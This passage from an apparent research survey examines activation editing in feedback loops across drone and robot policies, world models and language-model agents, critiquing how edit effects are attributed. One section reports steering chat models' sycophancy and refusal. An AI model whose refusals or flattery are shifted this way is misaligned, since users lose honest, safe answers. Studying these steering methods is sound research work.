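Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, give the controller more freedom. They work with a policy that flies eight small drones to their goals while avoiding obstacles. An SAE turns the activations into features, and a second, trained policy changes each selected feature z_j to

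z′_j = m_j z_j + c_j,

choosing new values of m_j and c_j for every drone at every step. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning to make the drones follow a speed profile, hold a formation or avoid surveillance cameras, and left the original policy's weights alone. With m_j = 1 and c_j = 0, the features stay the same but the network still receives the SAE's reconstruction in place of its own activations. A comparison with the unedited policy therefore also includes any reconstruction error, which was enough to stop OpenVLA.

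### The effect of an edit and its controller

With a fixed setting, the total effect answers a simple question: what happens if the neurons stay at α for the whole run? With feedback, there is no single α to ask about. The strength at each step depends on the state, which depends on the earlier strengths. The comparison with unedited rollouts is still a valid experiment, but it estimates the effect of the edit and its controller together. (Policy-gradient steering also learns from the outcomes of whole runs, but the vector it finds then stays fixed.)

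The record of a feedback run doesn't reliably show what the edit does. Suppose an edit pushes the arm upward, and a controller strengthens the edit whenever the arm is low. The strongest pushes then coincide with the lowest positions, so a researcher who correlates strength with height will wrongly conclude that the edit lowers the arm.

Two further experiments would help separate the effect of responding to the state from the effect of the chosen neurons. The researcher could record the edit strengths from one feedback run and replay them in runs with other starting positions, so that the strengths no longer respond to the state. If these runs do as well as the feedback run, responding to the state contributed little. The researcher could also keep the controller but have it push in a random direction, to test whether the chosen neurons matter. Comparing a PID controller with a constant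 α = 20 isolates neither effect, because the average strength may also differ.

A fixed-history test also becomes ambiguous. If the controller reads the recorded heights, its input doesn't show the arm rising, so it keeps increasing the strength to correct an error that it might already have corrected in a live run.

Learned controllers make attribution harder still. The reward for the learned version of CTRL-STEER includes task success, so the controller may have found edits that help with the task but are unrelated to speed. That would fit the LIBERO results, where success rose by about five points while average speed stayed the same. Das and colleagues give their controller the positions of surveillance cameras, which the drones' original policy never encountered in training. If the drones avoid the cameras, this shows that a controller can steer them through a few internal features, but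 it is not evidence that the original policy represents cameras.

### Output corrections that failed at every dose

Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, applied constant corrections to a robot's movements to find out why a policy had failed. The policy was a compressed version of Octo, a general-purpose, 12-layer robot policy. Jia kept eight of the layers and 86% of the parameters, and trained this "student" to match the internal activations of the original "teacher" and to predict the movements in recorded robot data.

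On 600 recorded trajectories, the student predicted the gripper's state 99.6% as accurately as the teacher and matched its error in the direction of movement. Jia then had both policies put an aubergine in a basket in a simulator. The teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 runs and the student in none. In the 24 runs with detailed records, the student got most of the way:

| Stage reached | Teacher | Student |
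|---|---|---|
| Moved the object | 20 | 18 |
| Grasped it | 20 | 11 |
| Held it for five steps | 19 | 11 |
| Brought it to the basket | 15 | 0 |

On four starting layouts where both policies failed, the student's vertical commands averaged 6.7 mm per step lower than the teacher's, and 10.3 mm lower in the last third of the run. This suggested that the student had a constant downward bias, which a constant upward correction might cancel. Jia added such a correction to every movement, with 36 runs for each correction size.

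| Upward correction per step | 0 | 2 mm | 4 mm | 6 mm | 8 mm | 12 mm | 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, successes | 19 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student, successes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No dose made the student succeed. The corrections did reach the arm, since they ruined the teacher's performance, so Jia takes the student's continued failure as evidence against a constant bias. The sweep is weaker evidence than the row of zeros makes it seem. At 8 mm and above, no policy could grasp the object, so those doses couldn't have shown whether a correction helps with carrying it. The doses small enough to allow grasping were smaller than the average shortfall in the last third.

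A second experiment avoids this problem. After the policy first commanded the gripper to close, Jia kept the vertical command from falling below a set minimum. The student still grasped the object in 16 or 17 of 36 runs, and its average vertical command after that point changed from downward to upward. But it succeeded in 0 and 2 of 36 runs with two different minimums, compared with 2 of 36 without one, so too little upward movement was not the only cause of failure.

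The student may have compensated for the corrections by changing its own commands, much as the policy on the line did with k = 0.5. Jia tried to measure this, but the commands varied by about 3 mm between runs, which was too much to detect a response to doses of 2 to 6 mm. In a few runs with the floor in place, the arm drifted further sideways. The original diagnosis of a shortfall is also uncertain, because the student and the teacher started from the same layout but had since moved into different states.

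Replacing half of the training data with 324 of the teacher's successful simulator runs helped the student, whereas further training on the original data and adding recordings from the same type of robot did not. On layouts absent from the teacher's runs, the retrained student succeeded in 18 of 36 runs and the teacher in 17, so eight layers are enough for the task. A student with the same amount of extra training but none of the teacher's runs never exceeded 1 in 36.

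Unlike the old data, the new data showed simulated images, contained only successes, used the teacher's own movements and covered states that arise in this task. Jia does not identify which of these differences mattered. The images deserve particular attention because the original 600 trajectories came from real robots. The student scored well on those trajectories but failed in the simulator, where it saw different images and its actions had consequences, so either difference could have contributed to the failure. Comparing the two policies frame by frame on the same simulated images would show how much of the failure was already present in single steps.

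The case also covers only one policy, one task and one simulator. Jia tried to repeat it on a second task, but the teacher succeeded only once in 32 attempts across three candidate tasks, so a compressed student could hardly have done worse.

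## World models edited once and then left to run

In the robot experiments, an edit affected later states by changing the robot's movements. In a world model, which predicts the next observation, an edit can affect later steps even if the actions stay the same. To predict further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as its next input, so, in the words of *JEPA-Anything* (2026), "representation errors become dynamical errors".

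World models differ from policies in that they don't choose actions. In the experiments below, both runs receive the same actions, so an edit can affect later steps only through the model's predictions and memory.

*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) and *DREAMSTEER* (2026) use "open-loop" in yet another sense, to describe a world model that runs on its own predictions without new real observations. Each state in such a run depends on the one before, so this is not a fixed-history test.

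### A correction and the eight steps after it

*RolloutFaith* covers three world models. DIAMOND generates each image from the previous four. DreamerV3 and STORM predict a compact code, which a decoder turns into an image. DreamerV3 keeps its memory in a recurrent state, and STORM stores a history of earlier steps.

The researchers gave each model a series of real images and let it predict four steps on its own. They edited its activations while it predicted the next step, then let it run for eight more steps without editing. The comparison run had the same real images, actions and random draws. Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, proposed sharing random draws between two runs that differ in their actions. Because the model generates the original run, a researcher already has its random draws, whereas those for a real video would have to be estimated. Ma and colleagues have not yet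 reported experiments.

Let q_e(h) be the quality of the edited run's prediction h steps after the edit, from 0 to 100, and let q_u(h) be the quality of the unedited run's. The two measures are

immediate gain = E[q_e(0) − q_u(0)],

sustained gain = E[(1/8) Σ_(h=1 to 8) (q_e(h) − q_u(h))],

where E is an average over test episodes or game levels. The sum leaves out the few frames that can't be scored. Quality means the overlap between the predicted and real outlines in Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole. In Crafter, a survival game, it is the accuracy of the map tiles, and in CoinRun, a platform game, the accuracy of the terrain. A point on one scale is not comparable to a point on another.

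The immediate gain is a single-step measurement. The network runs unedited from step 1 onwards, so the sustained gain comes entirely from the state that the edit leaves behind (a state-carried effect, in the terms used for policies).

In one CoinRun level, an edit to STORM raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% in the edited run and 61.3% in the unedited one. The gain from the edit had shrunk from 24.2 points to 8.7, which is less than the edited run's drop of about 26 points because the unedited run also lost about 11. The researchers chose this level to illustrate a visible repair that fades, and the average gain over all CoinRun levels was much smaller.

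### Corrections copied from real observations

The edit in that example is a reference patch, which replaces the model's activations with those the model computes from real observations instead of its own predictions. A model running on its own wouldn't have these observations, so the patch tests how much a correction at that point in the network could achieve. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

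| World model | Task | At the edit | Average over the next 8 steps | At step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 8.02 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 12.71 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 1.47 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 1.97 |
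| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 8.09 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 2.65 |

In all nine combinations, the patch improved later predictions, and the 95% intervals for both the immediate and sustained gains exclude zero. By step 8, however, the gain for DIAMOND in CoinRun was no longer clearly positive (95% interval −0.83 to 3.76).

In six rows the sustained gain is smaller than the immediate one, but for DIAMOND in Cartpole the gain rose from 5.97 to 12.71 by step 8. The gain can grow even if the edited predictions don't improve, as long as the unedited predictions get worse. If a model multiplies its errors by m at each step, removing an error of size c now makes a difference of c·m^h after h steps. The rise in Cartpole over eight steps corresponds to an m of about 1.1, the same factor by which the policy on the line enlarged a displacement when k = −0.1. The overlap between two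 outlines isn't a distance, so the match gives a sense of the growth rate but doesn't identify its cause.

The size of the gain also depends on the actions that follow. For STORM in Crafter, the sustained gain was 2.24 points when later actions varied little and 4.81 points when they varied more. If a policy were choosing actions from the edited predictions, the actions would change too, and these experiments don't measure that effect.

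### When the immediate and later effects disagree

An edit can make the current prediction worse and later ones better. Suppose a model predicts a cart's position correctly, but the velocity in its memory is too high by 1 cm per step. An edit corrects the velocity but also shifts the predicted position by 2 cm. The position error immediately rises from 0 to 2 cm and stays there. Without the edit, the error would grow by 1 cm per step, averaging 4.5 cm over the next eight steps.

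For a small edit, *RolloutFaith* gives the general form. If δ is the change in the model's state, the gain after h steps is approximately

g_h · (J_(h−1) … J_1 J_0 δ).

Each matrix J describes how a small change in the state at one step alters the next state, and g_h describes how the score responds to changes in the state at step h. The immediate gain is only g_0 · δ. In the cart example, δ is +2 in position and −1 in velocity. Each J adds the velocity change to the position change, so after h steps the edit has shifted the position by 2 − h.

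The researchers looked for such cases among ten fitted editors, which have to estimate a correction without the reference activations. The simplest adds the average correction from the training data. Others include:

- **PCA + ridge**, which uses regression to predict how far to push along the main directions of the training corrections.
- **The inverse probe**, which starts from a linear readout of the scene and calculates the activation change that would produce the desired reading.
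- **LoReFT**, which learns a few directions and how far to push along each, so as to reduce the error in the edited image.
- **Concept DAS**, which learns directions along which swapping activations between the model's own run and the reference gives matching outputs.

In 25 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, the average immediate and sustained gains have opposite signs. The table gives four examples, with 95% intervals in brackets.

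| World model and task | Editor | Immediate gain | Sustained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | LoReFT | −0.50 [−1.12, −0.002] | +0.18 [−0.30, 0.66] |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | Concept DAS | +0.40 [0.08, 0.88] | −0.23 [−0.73, 0.26] |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | PCA + ridge | −0.06 [−0.32, 0.17] | +0.24 [0.03, 0.43] |
| STORM, Cartpole | Inverse probe | −0.28 [−0.57, −0.02] | +0.02 [−0.30, 0.31] |

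At least one interval includes zero in every row and in each of the other 21 cases. The data therefore don't establish a reversal for any single editor, but they show clear changes in the size of an effect over time.

Most of the fitted editors' gains were small, and the reference patch beat the best of them in eight of the nine combinations. For STORM in Cartpole, LoReFT had a sustained gain of 0.59 points, while a control push of the same length in the reference direction gained 10.02, which suggests that LoReFT's direction was wrong. For DIAMOND in Crafter, LoReFT gained 0.18 points and the same control gained only 0.48. The full reference patch gained 10.76, so LoReFT's push was probably too short.

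The exception was DreamerV3 in Cartpole, where LoReFT gained 3.22 points and the reference patch gained 0.92, so the reference patch is not an upper limit. In DreamerV3, the patch corrects the code for one step but leaves the recurrent memory unchanged at that step, and a different code may do more to offset errors already in the memory.

The researchers fitted the editors to only 15 to 36 examples per task and chose the editors' settings using a separate validation set. The sustained gain was lower on the test data than on the validation data in 68 of the 90 combinations, and more than a quarter of the combinations helped on the validation data but did harm on the test data.

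### Finding what carries the edit forward

To find out where an edit's effect persists, the researchers restored one part of the model's state to its unedited value. They call this component restoration, and it has four steps:

1. Run the model without the edit and save its state at step 1.
2. Run it again with the edit at step 0, using the same actions and random draws.
3. At step 1 of the edited run, replace one part of the state with the saved value, then let the model continue to step 24.
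4. Compare the average gain over steps 9 to 24 with and without the replacement.

In DreamerV3 and STORM, the researchers restored either the newest code or the memory to its unedited value. DIAMOND has no separate memory, so they restored either its newest frame or the three frames before it. As a check, they also restored both parts together, which reproduced the unedited run exactly.

| World model and task | Edit | Later gain | Newest frame or code restored | Memory or older frames restored |
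|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | Reference patch | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | Reference patch | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | Reference patch | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | LoReFT | 4.75 | 4.74 | 0.20 |
| STORM, Crafter | Reference patch | 1.88 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| STORM, Cartpole | Reference patch | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, restoring the newest frame removed the gain. In DreamerV3, the edit changed only the code, but restoring the recurrent state removed nearly all of the gain. The recurrent state had already taken in the edited code by step 1, so replacing the next code was too late. Restoring the code at step 0 would have undone the edit completely. Which part carries an effect therefore depends on when the researcher restores it.

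Restoring either the code or the memory removed part of STORM's gain. In Cartpole, restoring the code removed 3.10 points and restoring the memory removed 2.80, which together are slightly more than the whole gain of 5.54. By the formula above, the two losses should add up to the gain when edits are small. DIAMOND's losses in Cartpole add up to 15.00 points against a gain of 12.88, so its two parts interact, much as treatment and aspirin did in Pearl's example.

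Restoring one part creates a mixed state that no ordinary run would produce, and this mismatch might itself change the predictions. To control for this, the researchers repeated some restorations after random edits of the same length and subtracted the loss after the random edit from the loss after the reference patch. In Cartpole, the remaining loss was 0.96 points for DreamerV3's memory (95% interval 0.41 to 1.49), 3.55 for STORM's code (2.00 to 5.14) and 2.84 for STORM's memory (1.41 to 4.38). For STORM in Crafter, all the intervals include zero. DIAMOND has no such control, but it passes only the four frames forward, so any effects have to travel through them.

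Restoration can also help when an edit is harmful. LoReFT lowered STORM's later quality in Crafter by 1.44 points, and restoring either part of the state reduced that drop to about 0.2 points or less. The same parts of the state can therefore carry harmful effects as well as helpful ones.

### Training an editor on later frames

LoReFT learns to improve the edited image, while the sustained gain depends on the images that follow. The researchers therefore trained a second version, Delayed LoReFT, to reduce the average error of the next four predictions:

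loss = (1/4) Σ_(k=1 to 4) error(predicted image at t + k, real image at t + k).

During Delayed LoReFT's training, the world model runs for four steps after the edit. The researchers calculate how each adjustment to the editor would change those later images, and they keep the world model's weights fixed. In use, Delayed LoReFT still makes only one edit. The table lists the sustained gain for the original version first, then the delayed version.

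| World model | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | +0.18 → +0.24 | +0.32 → +3.24 | +0.39 → −1.17 |
| DreamerV3 | −0.12 → −0.17 | +3.22 → +3.46 | +0.30 → +0.14 |
| STORM | −1.07 → −0.60 | +0.59 → +0.75 | +0.08 → −1.06 |

The clearest improvement was for DIAMOND in Cartpole. The immediate gain was only 0.34 points (interval −0.02 to 0.72), but by step 8 it had reached 4.92 points (2.95 to 6.95), though the reference patch still gained much more. A test of the edited frame alone would therefore have given little sign of the benefit.

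Delayed LoReFT did better than the original in all three Cartpole comparisons and worse in all three CoinRun ones. In CoinRun, it lowered DIAMOND's immediate quality by 8.67 points. The training loss doesn't discourage such damage because it doesn't include the edited frame. The editor improved later frames by 1.06 points on the validation levels, which might have made the damage worthwhile, but it made them worse on the test levels.

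The researchers emphasise that the delayed version won more often over time. It won three of the nine comparisons at the edit, five over the next eight steps and six over steps 17 to 24. Six wins in nine is weak evidence, since nine tosses of a fair coin give at least six heads about a quarter of the time. The large improvement in one Cartpole model is better evidence than the win count that training on later frames can help.

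### Placing a model on a different future

The edits in *RolloutFaith* are meant to bring a model back to what really happened. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) instead used a one-time edit to move a model onto a different future. Their model predicts the motion of two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. It receives positions and velocities as numbers and keeps a recurrent state of 192 values. A typical edit has to make the model continue as if one disc had been moving faster to the right.

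The researchers first changed a disc's velocity in the model's input and recorded how the 192 values differed from those in the original run. They did this for 1,024 examples and found the directions that accounted for most of the differences. A regression then predicted how far to move along each direction, given the original positions and velocities and the requested change. For a new request, they added the resulting vector once and let the model run for 12 steps without further observations or edits.

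Of the several numbers of directions tested, four was the smallest that met the criteria. The procedure was then fixed and repeated on three newly trained networks. A network passed if at least 80% of its runs met every criterion, both among runs without collisions and among those where the discs collided.

| New network | Without collisions | With collisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | Pass |
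| 2 | 100.0% | 92.2% | Pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | Fail |

Two of the three passes met the criterion the researchers had set in advance. Random pushes of the same length did not meet it in any of the networks. The researchers had fitted the four directions only to single changes, but the directions also worked for requests to change both velocity components of a disc at once.

Using a linear approximation of the model's next step, Liu and Chen estimated that only 1.6% of the squared response to the edit stayed in those four directions, while the rest spread through the other 188 dimensions. Four numbers were enough to start the new trajectory, but the model didn't keep storing it in them. This resembles DreamerV3, where the edit entered through the code and continued through the memory.

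*RolloutFaith* includes an editor adapted from this method. The editor's sustained gain was 1.09 points for DreamerV3 in Cartpole but at most 0.38 in the other eight combinations. The conditions were much less favourable than in Liu and Chen's test, with images instead of numbers and at most 36 fitting examples instead of 1,024. Liu and Chen had also trained their world model on data that was half altered trajectories, so it had already learned to continue from the kind of change their edits were meant to make.

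They tried the same approach with position, shifting one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units. The patched runs met the accuracy criteria in all three development networks, but so did runs with a random push and runs with no patch. The criteria may be too loose to detect shifts this small. The published limits for velocity edits allow the edited quantity to be wrong by 0.39 of its typical spread in runs without collisions, and the largest position shift is at most 0.36 of the spread for position. If the same limits applied to position, a run in which the edit had no effect would be close enough to pass.

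The two smaller velocity changes also fall within that limit, so some of the successful velocity runs might have passed without a patch. The failure of random pushes doesn't rule this out, because a random push can fail by damaging the state. Measuring how much the edit contributed would require comparing patched and unpatched runs separately for each size of change.

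## Language-model agents with fixed and regenerated histories

The world models carried the effects of an edit forward through their memory or their own predicted frames. A language-model agent also carries them forward in text. The model reads a transcript, adds a token (a word or word fragment), and reads the longer transcript to choose the next token. When the agent acts, the program that runs it adds the action and its result to the transcript. The state at each step therefore includes all of the model's earlier writing and actions that are in the transcript.

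In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, navigate live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. The prompt also contained up to three of the agent's previous steps. In about half of the steps with a valid choice, the agent had used the same page element before. When the researchers corrupted the action list with random noise in these cases, the agent could still recover the element from its history. An edit to one part of the state can therefore appear to have no effect because the agent's earlier actions contain the same information.

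### Answer probabilities and written answers

This feedback begins within a single answer, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested the same edits with and without this feedback. Raj used contrastive activation addition, the method that failed at the fork in the gridworld, to steer behaviours including sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear), refusal and hallucination in four chat models of seven to eight billion parameters.

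The main test gave the model a question with two possible answers, one that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. If the model's raw scores for these answers are z₊ and z₋, the measure is

e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋)),

which is the probability of the first answer when only these two count. The model writes nothing, so this is a single-step test. Raj chose the layer and strength of each edit on one set of questions, with a limit on how far the model's accuracy on three general benchmarks could fall. The edits then shifted the probability in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on new questions, almost the same as the 0.125 on the original ones.

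Raj then had the models write free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, using edits chosen to lower accuracy by no more than three points. Another language model, which was not told which edit produced each answer, scored the answers from 0 to 4 for the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unedited | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
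| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy responded as the probabilities suggested. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, and steering in either direction made the models hallucinate more.

Unfamiliar questions are probably not the whole explanation for hallucination. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a separate test of common misconceptions, the same edits moved the probabilities as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. But free writing differs from a two-choice question both in its feedback and in giving the model no answers to choose from. To separate these effects, a researcher could measure how steering changes each next-token probability along answers written by the unedited model. If steering down made false statements in those answers less likely, the feedback would be a more plausible cause of the reversal.

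Some written answers also failed to end, which can't happen in a two-choice test. In 12 of 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer was still unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, seven when steering away from refusal and five when steering towards hallucination. Raj removed these sets before scoring, so the averages leave out some of the edits' most extreme effects. Nobody checked the scores against human ratings.

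*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports a more reassuring comparison of several methods. The difference between two average activations usually ranked first, both on multiple-choice questions and in free text. The main score for free text was the gap between steering up and steering down. On Raj's figures, this gap would be 1.42 for sycophancy, 0.26 for refusal and about zero for hallucination. It would correctly identify sycophancy as the easiest to steer, but it would not show that steering towards refusal moved the score the wrong way. The ranking of methods can also stay the same when every method works less well in free text.

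### Message effects along recorded games

In the games that Lorè and colleagues studied, feedback runs from one round to the next. Two copies of a model each choose A or B for ten rounds. In some games they also exchange a short, non-binding message before each choice. The study measures switching, the share of the nine transitions between rounds at which an agent changes its action. Across four models and four games, messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%.

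These figures come from live games. The fixed-history test used recorded games with messages and kept, replaced or deleted only the current message. Write p for the recomputed probability of choosing A in one round, and r for the same probability in the next round. If the model drew the two actions independently, the chance of a switch would be

p(1 − r) + r(1 − p) = (r − p)² + p(1 − p) + r(1 − r).

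The squared term measures how far the probability moves between rounds, and the other terms measure uncertainty within each round. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.1, the movement contributes 0.64 and the uncertainty 0.18, so the chance of a switch is 82%. If it stays at 0.5, the chance of a switch is 50%, all from uncertainty.

| Model | Live games: reduction from messages | Recorded games: reduction from the current message |
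|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 points | −0.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 points | −0.4 points |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 points | 4.4 points |

The two columns describe different changes, because the live comparison removes every message from the game, while the recorded one removes only the latest. Lorè and colleagues suggest that Granite's large effect comes from earlier messages, the agent's own words, or the way the interaction builds up.

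Another possible explanation is the formula. Suppose an agent always plays A when it has a message and always plays the opposite of its own last move when it doesn't. In live games it never switches with messages and always switches without them. Suppose it is then tested on a recorded game with messages, in which every move was A. If the current message is present, the agent chooses A each time, so p and r are both 1. If the message is deleted, the agent sees that its last recorded move was A and chooses B, so p and r are both 0. The formula gives zero in both cases. Deleting the message reverses every choice, but the measured effect on switching is zero because the agent never sees its own new move.

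Some of the models played much like this example. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched at all nine transitions. Comparing the recomputed probabilities with each agent's previous recorded move would show whether the formula obscured this alternation in Granite.

The researchers could still use the recorded games to separate what a message contained from how the prompt presented it. For Qwen, four unrelated sentences (beginning "The sky is blue") reduced expected switching by 7.4 points when the prompt called them unrelated text, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt attributed them to the other player. For Falcon, the unrelated text reduced switching about as much as the real messages did, so the messages' benefit may have little to do with strategy.

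The researchers then varied the other player's last move along with the message. In Gemma, a self-interested message raised expected switching by 11.9 points relative to a message about mutual benefit if the other player had just chosen A, but lowered it by 24.3 points if the other player had chosen B. The average effect of a message therefore depends on how often each move appears in the recorded games, and an edit that changes play will also change those frequencies.

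### Removing a direction from live games

Lorè and colleagues then edited activations in Qwen and Falcon during the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which B always earns a player more but both players do better if both choose A than if both choose B. They tested every second layer of each 28-layer model. At each tested layer, they computed the direction v from activations at the last token of the prompt, as the scaled difference between the average after mutual-benefit messages and the average after self-interested messages. Half of the activations in each average followed an A from the other player and half followed a B, so that v would not simply reflect that player's last move.

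For the single-step test, they added αv to the activations on 150 prompts that they had not used to find v, with α between −2 and 2. They measured how fast the gap between the model's raw scores for A and B changed with α, then subtracted the rate for a random direction of the same length. For the live test, they removed the activation's component along v each time the model chose an action. They did not edit the model while it wrote messages, although the messages could still change in response to different moves. They ran 60 pairs of edited and unedited games for each layer.

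| Layer | Qwen: slope | Qwen: change in switching | Falcon: slope | Falcon: change in switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.0 points | 0.002 | +0.4 points |
| 4 | −0.024 | +1.6 | 0.003 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 0.022 | 0.0 | 0.004 | −1.0 |
| 8 | 0.067 | 0.0 | 0.011 | +0.1 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.0 | −0.004 | −0.6 |
| 12 | −0.029 | 0.0 | 0.000 | +0.5 |
| 14 | 0.071 | −0.3 | 0.005 | −0.7 |
| 16 | 0.076 | −0.2 | 0.000 | +0.1 |
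| 18 | 0.099 | +1.6 | 0.030 | −5.0 |
| 20 | 0.098 | +9.9 | 0.035 | +58.1 |
| 22 | 0.209 | +64.0 | 0.028 | +52.0 |
| 24 | 0.162 | +36.5 | 0.025 | +13.3 |
| 26 | 0.130 | −3.4 | 0.023 | +30.6 |
| 28 | 0.121 | +7.6 | 0.022 | +1.9 |

After correction for testing many layers, the increases at layers 20, 22 and 24 are statistically significant in both models, and the increase at layer 26 is significant in Falcon.

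In each model, the layer with the largest slope also had the largest live change (layer 22 in Qwen, layer 20 in Falcon), but the slopes were often a poor guide to the size of the change. The rank correlation between slope and change across all 14 layers is only about 0.4 in each model. Falcon's slope is slightly higher at layer 18 than at layer 22, yet switching fell by 5 points at layer 18 and rose by 52 at layer 22. Qwen's slope at layer 26 is the third largest in the model, but the edit there had no clear effect.

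Part of the mismatch arises because the tests use different edits. Removing the component along v changes the score gap by roughly −slope × (h·v), where h·v is the amount of v in the activation h. A layer with a small slope can therefore produce a large change if its activations contain a lot of v. This may explain why Falcon's largest change in switching is almost as big as Qwen's, although its slopes in the late layers are roughly three to seven times smaller.

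Switching also depends on more than the score gap. An edit that pushed every choice strongly towards B would make the agent always play B and never switch. The edit at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. An agent that chose A with a fixed probability p, independently each round, would switch with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The edited agent was also confident in each choice, with an average uncertainty equal to that of a 97% preference for one letter. The edit therefore made the agent alternate, with each choice probably depending on the moves before it.

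A fairer single-step test would apply the removal once to each prompt in the recorded, unedited games. Both tests would then use the same edit, so any remaining mismatch would come from the changed history.

Lorè and colleagues used random directions as controls only when adding a vector, so the live test, which removes one, has no matching control. Removing some other direction at layer 22 might also disrupt play. Results from the early layers show that removing a direction doesn't always disrupt play, but they don't rule out that it would in later layers. The two kinds of message also favour different actions, so v may partly represent "choose A".

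### Web agents one step after a change

In these games, an edited run can differ from an unedited one only in the moves and the short messages, while on a website, a different click can change nearly the whole prompt.

Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent that sometimes invented actions that weren't on the list it was given. Invented actions made up 32.6% of 2,071 recorded actions. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict them from the model's activations, then steered the model along the classifier's direction. At the best setting, steering turned 85.4% of invented actions into valid ones and 7.0% of valid actions into invented ones. If those rates held throughout a steered run, about 9.5% of actions would be invented. But the rates come from single steps in recorded states, and a valid action isn't necessarily useful. The rates also depend on the state. When the researchers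 presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of as JSON, steering corrected only 58.1% of invented actions.

To see how quickly the states change, they removed the agent's chosen valid action from the list and ran the agent again. This is a one-time edit to the input followed by a free run. They compared two pages by dividing the number of words that appear in both by the number that appear in either.

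| Measure | At the removal | One step later | Two steps later | Three steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action in both runs | – | 28.1% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Page similarity | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.634 | 0.672 |
| Change in rate of invented actions | +38.0 points | −8.5 points | −6.7 points | +12.1 points |

One step after the changed action, the runs chose the same action only 28.1% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the runs are by then in entirely different parts of the website. The page similarity is weaker evidence for this, since about half of the words still match and the similarity rises again later. Live websites can also change between visits, so repeating some runs without removing anything would show how much disagreement arises anyway. Even so, the runs are no longer the matched pair that activation patching needs.

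The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts have the same structure and differ in one name. A patch at the position of that name transfers the difference between the two landmarks and little else. After the web agents diverge, position 500 might hold a button label in one prompt and part of a heading in the other. The lists of actions and the agents' records of what they have done also differ. A patch between these runs transfers all the differences together, so a change in the output can't be traced to any one of them. If the patch has no effect, that may be because the activation is meaningless in its new position.

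A researcher can still build a matched pair at each step by making a small change to the current prompt, instead of taking activations from a parallel run. One such change is to remove an action from the list, but the agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases and found another valid action in the rest. Each pair would also describe only the step it was built for. The projection used in the repeated games avoids the problem because it needs no second run.

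Patching within one prompt can still help identify which part of the prompt contributes to an error. Aghzal and colleagues took cases where the agent invented an element beginning with "Search", corrupted one part of the prompt with noise, and restored the original activations layer by layer. Restoring activations in the action list recovered up to 0.36 of the probability of "Search", compared with less than 0.02 for the task description. This suggests that the action list contributes to the error, but does not show which property of the list leads the agent to invent an element.

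### A four-step run with fresh and shared draws

When an agent's run diverges after a change, randomness in its later choices may cause part of the divergence. In a draft paper, Mahale uses a four-action chain to work out what happens when a researcher draws those choices afresh or reuses the original random draws. The results are simple enough to check by hand.

Each action is 0 or 1. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are fair coin tosses. Step 1 represents looking up information, and step 3 represents acting on it. Step 3 copies step 1 if a random number u between 0 and 1 is below q = 0.9, and otherwise does the opposite. With w = 0.5, the outcome is

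y = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₃ = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃.

Steps 0 and 2 do not affect anything. In the recorded run, the actions are 0, 1, 1, 1 and u is 0.77, so y = 1. To test a step, the researcher redraws its action from the same probabilities, computes the average outcome, and subtracts the recorded outcome of 1.

| Step | Role | Total effect, fresh draws | Total effect, shared draws | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
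| 0 | None | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Looks up information | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | None | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Acts on the information | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

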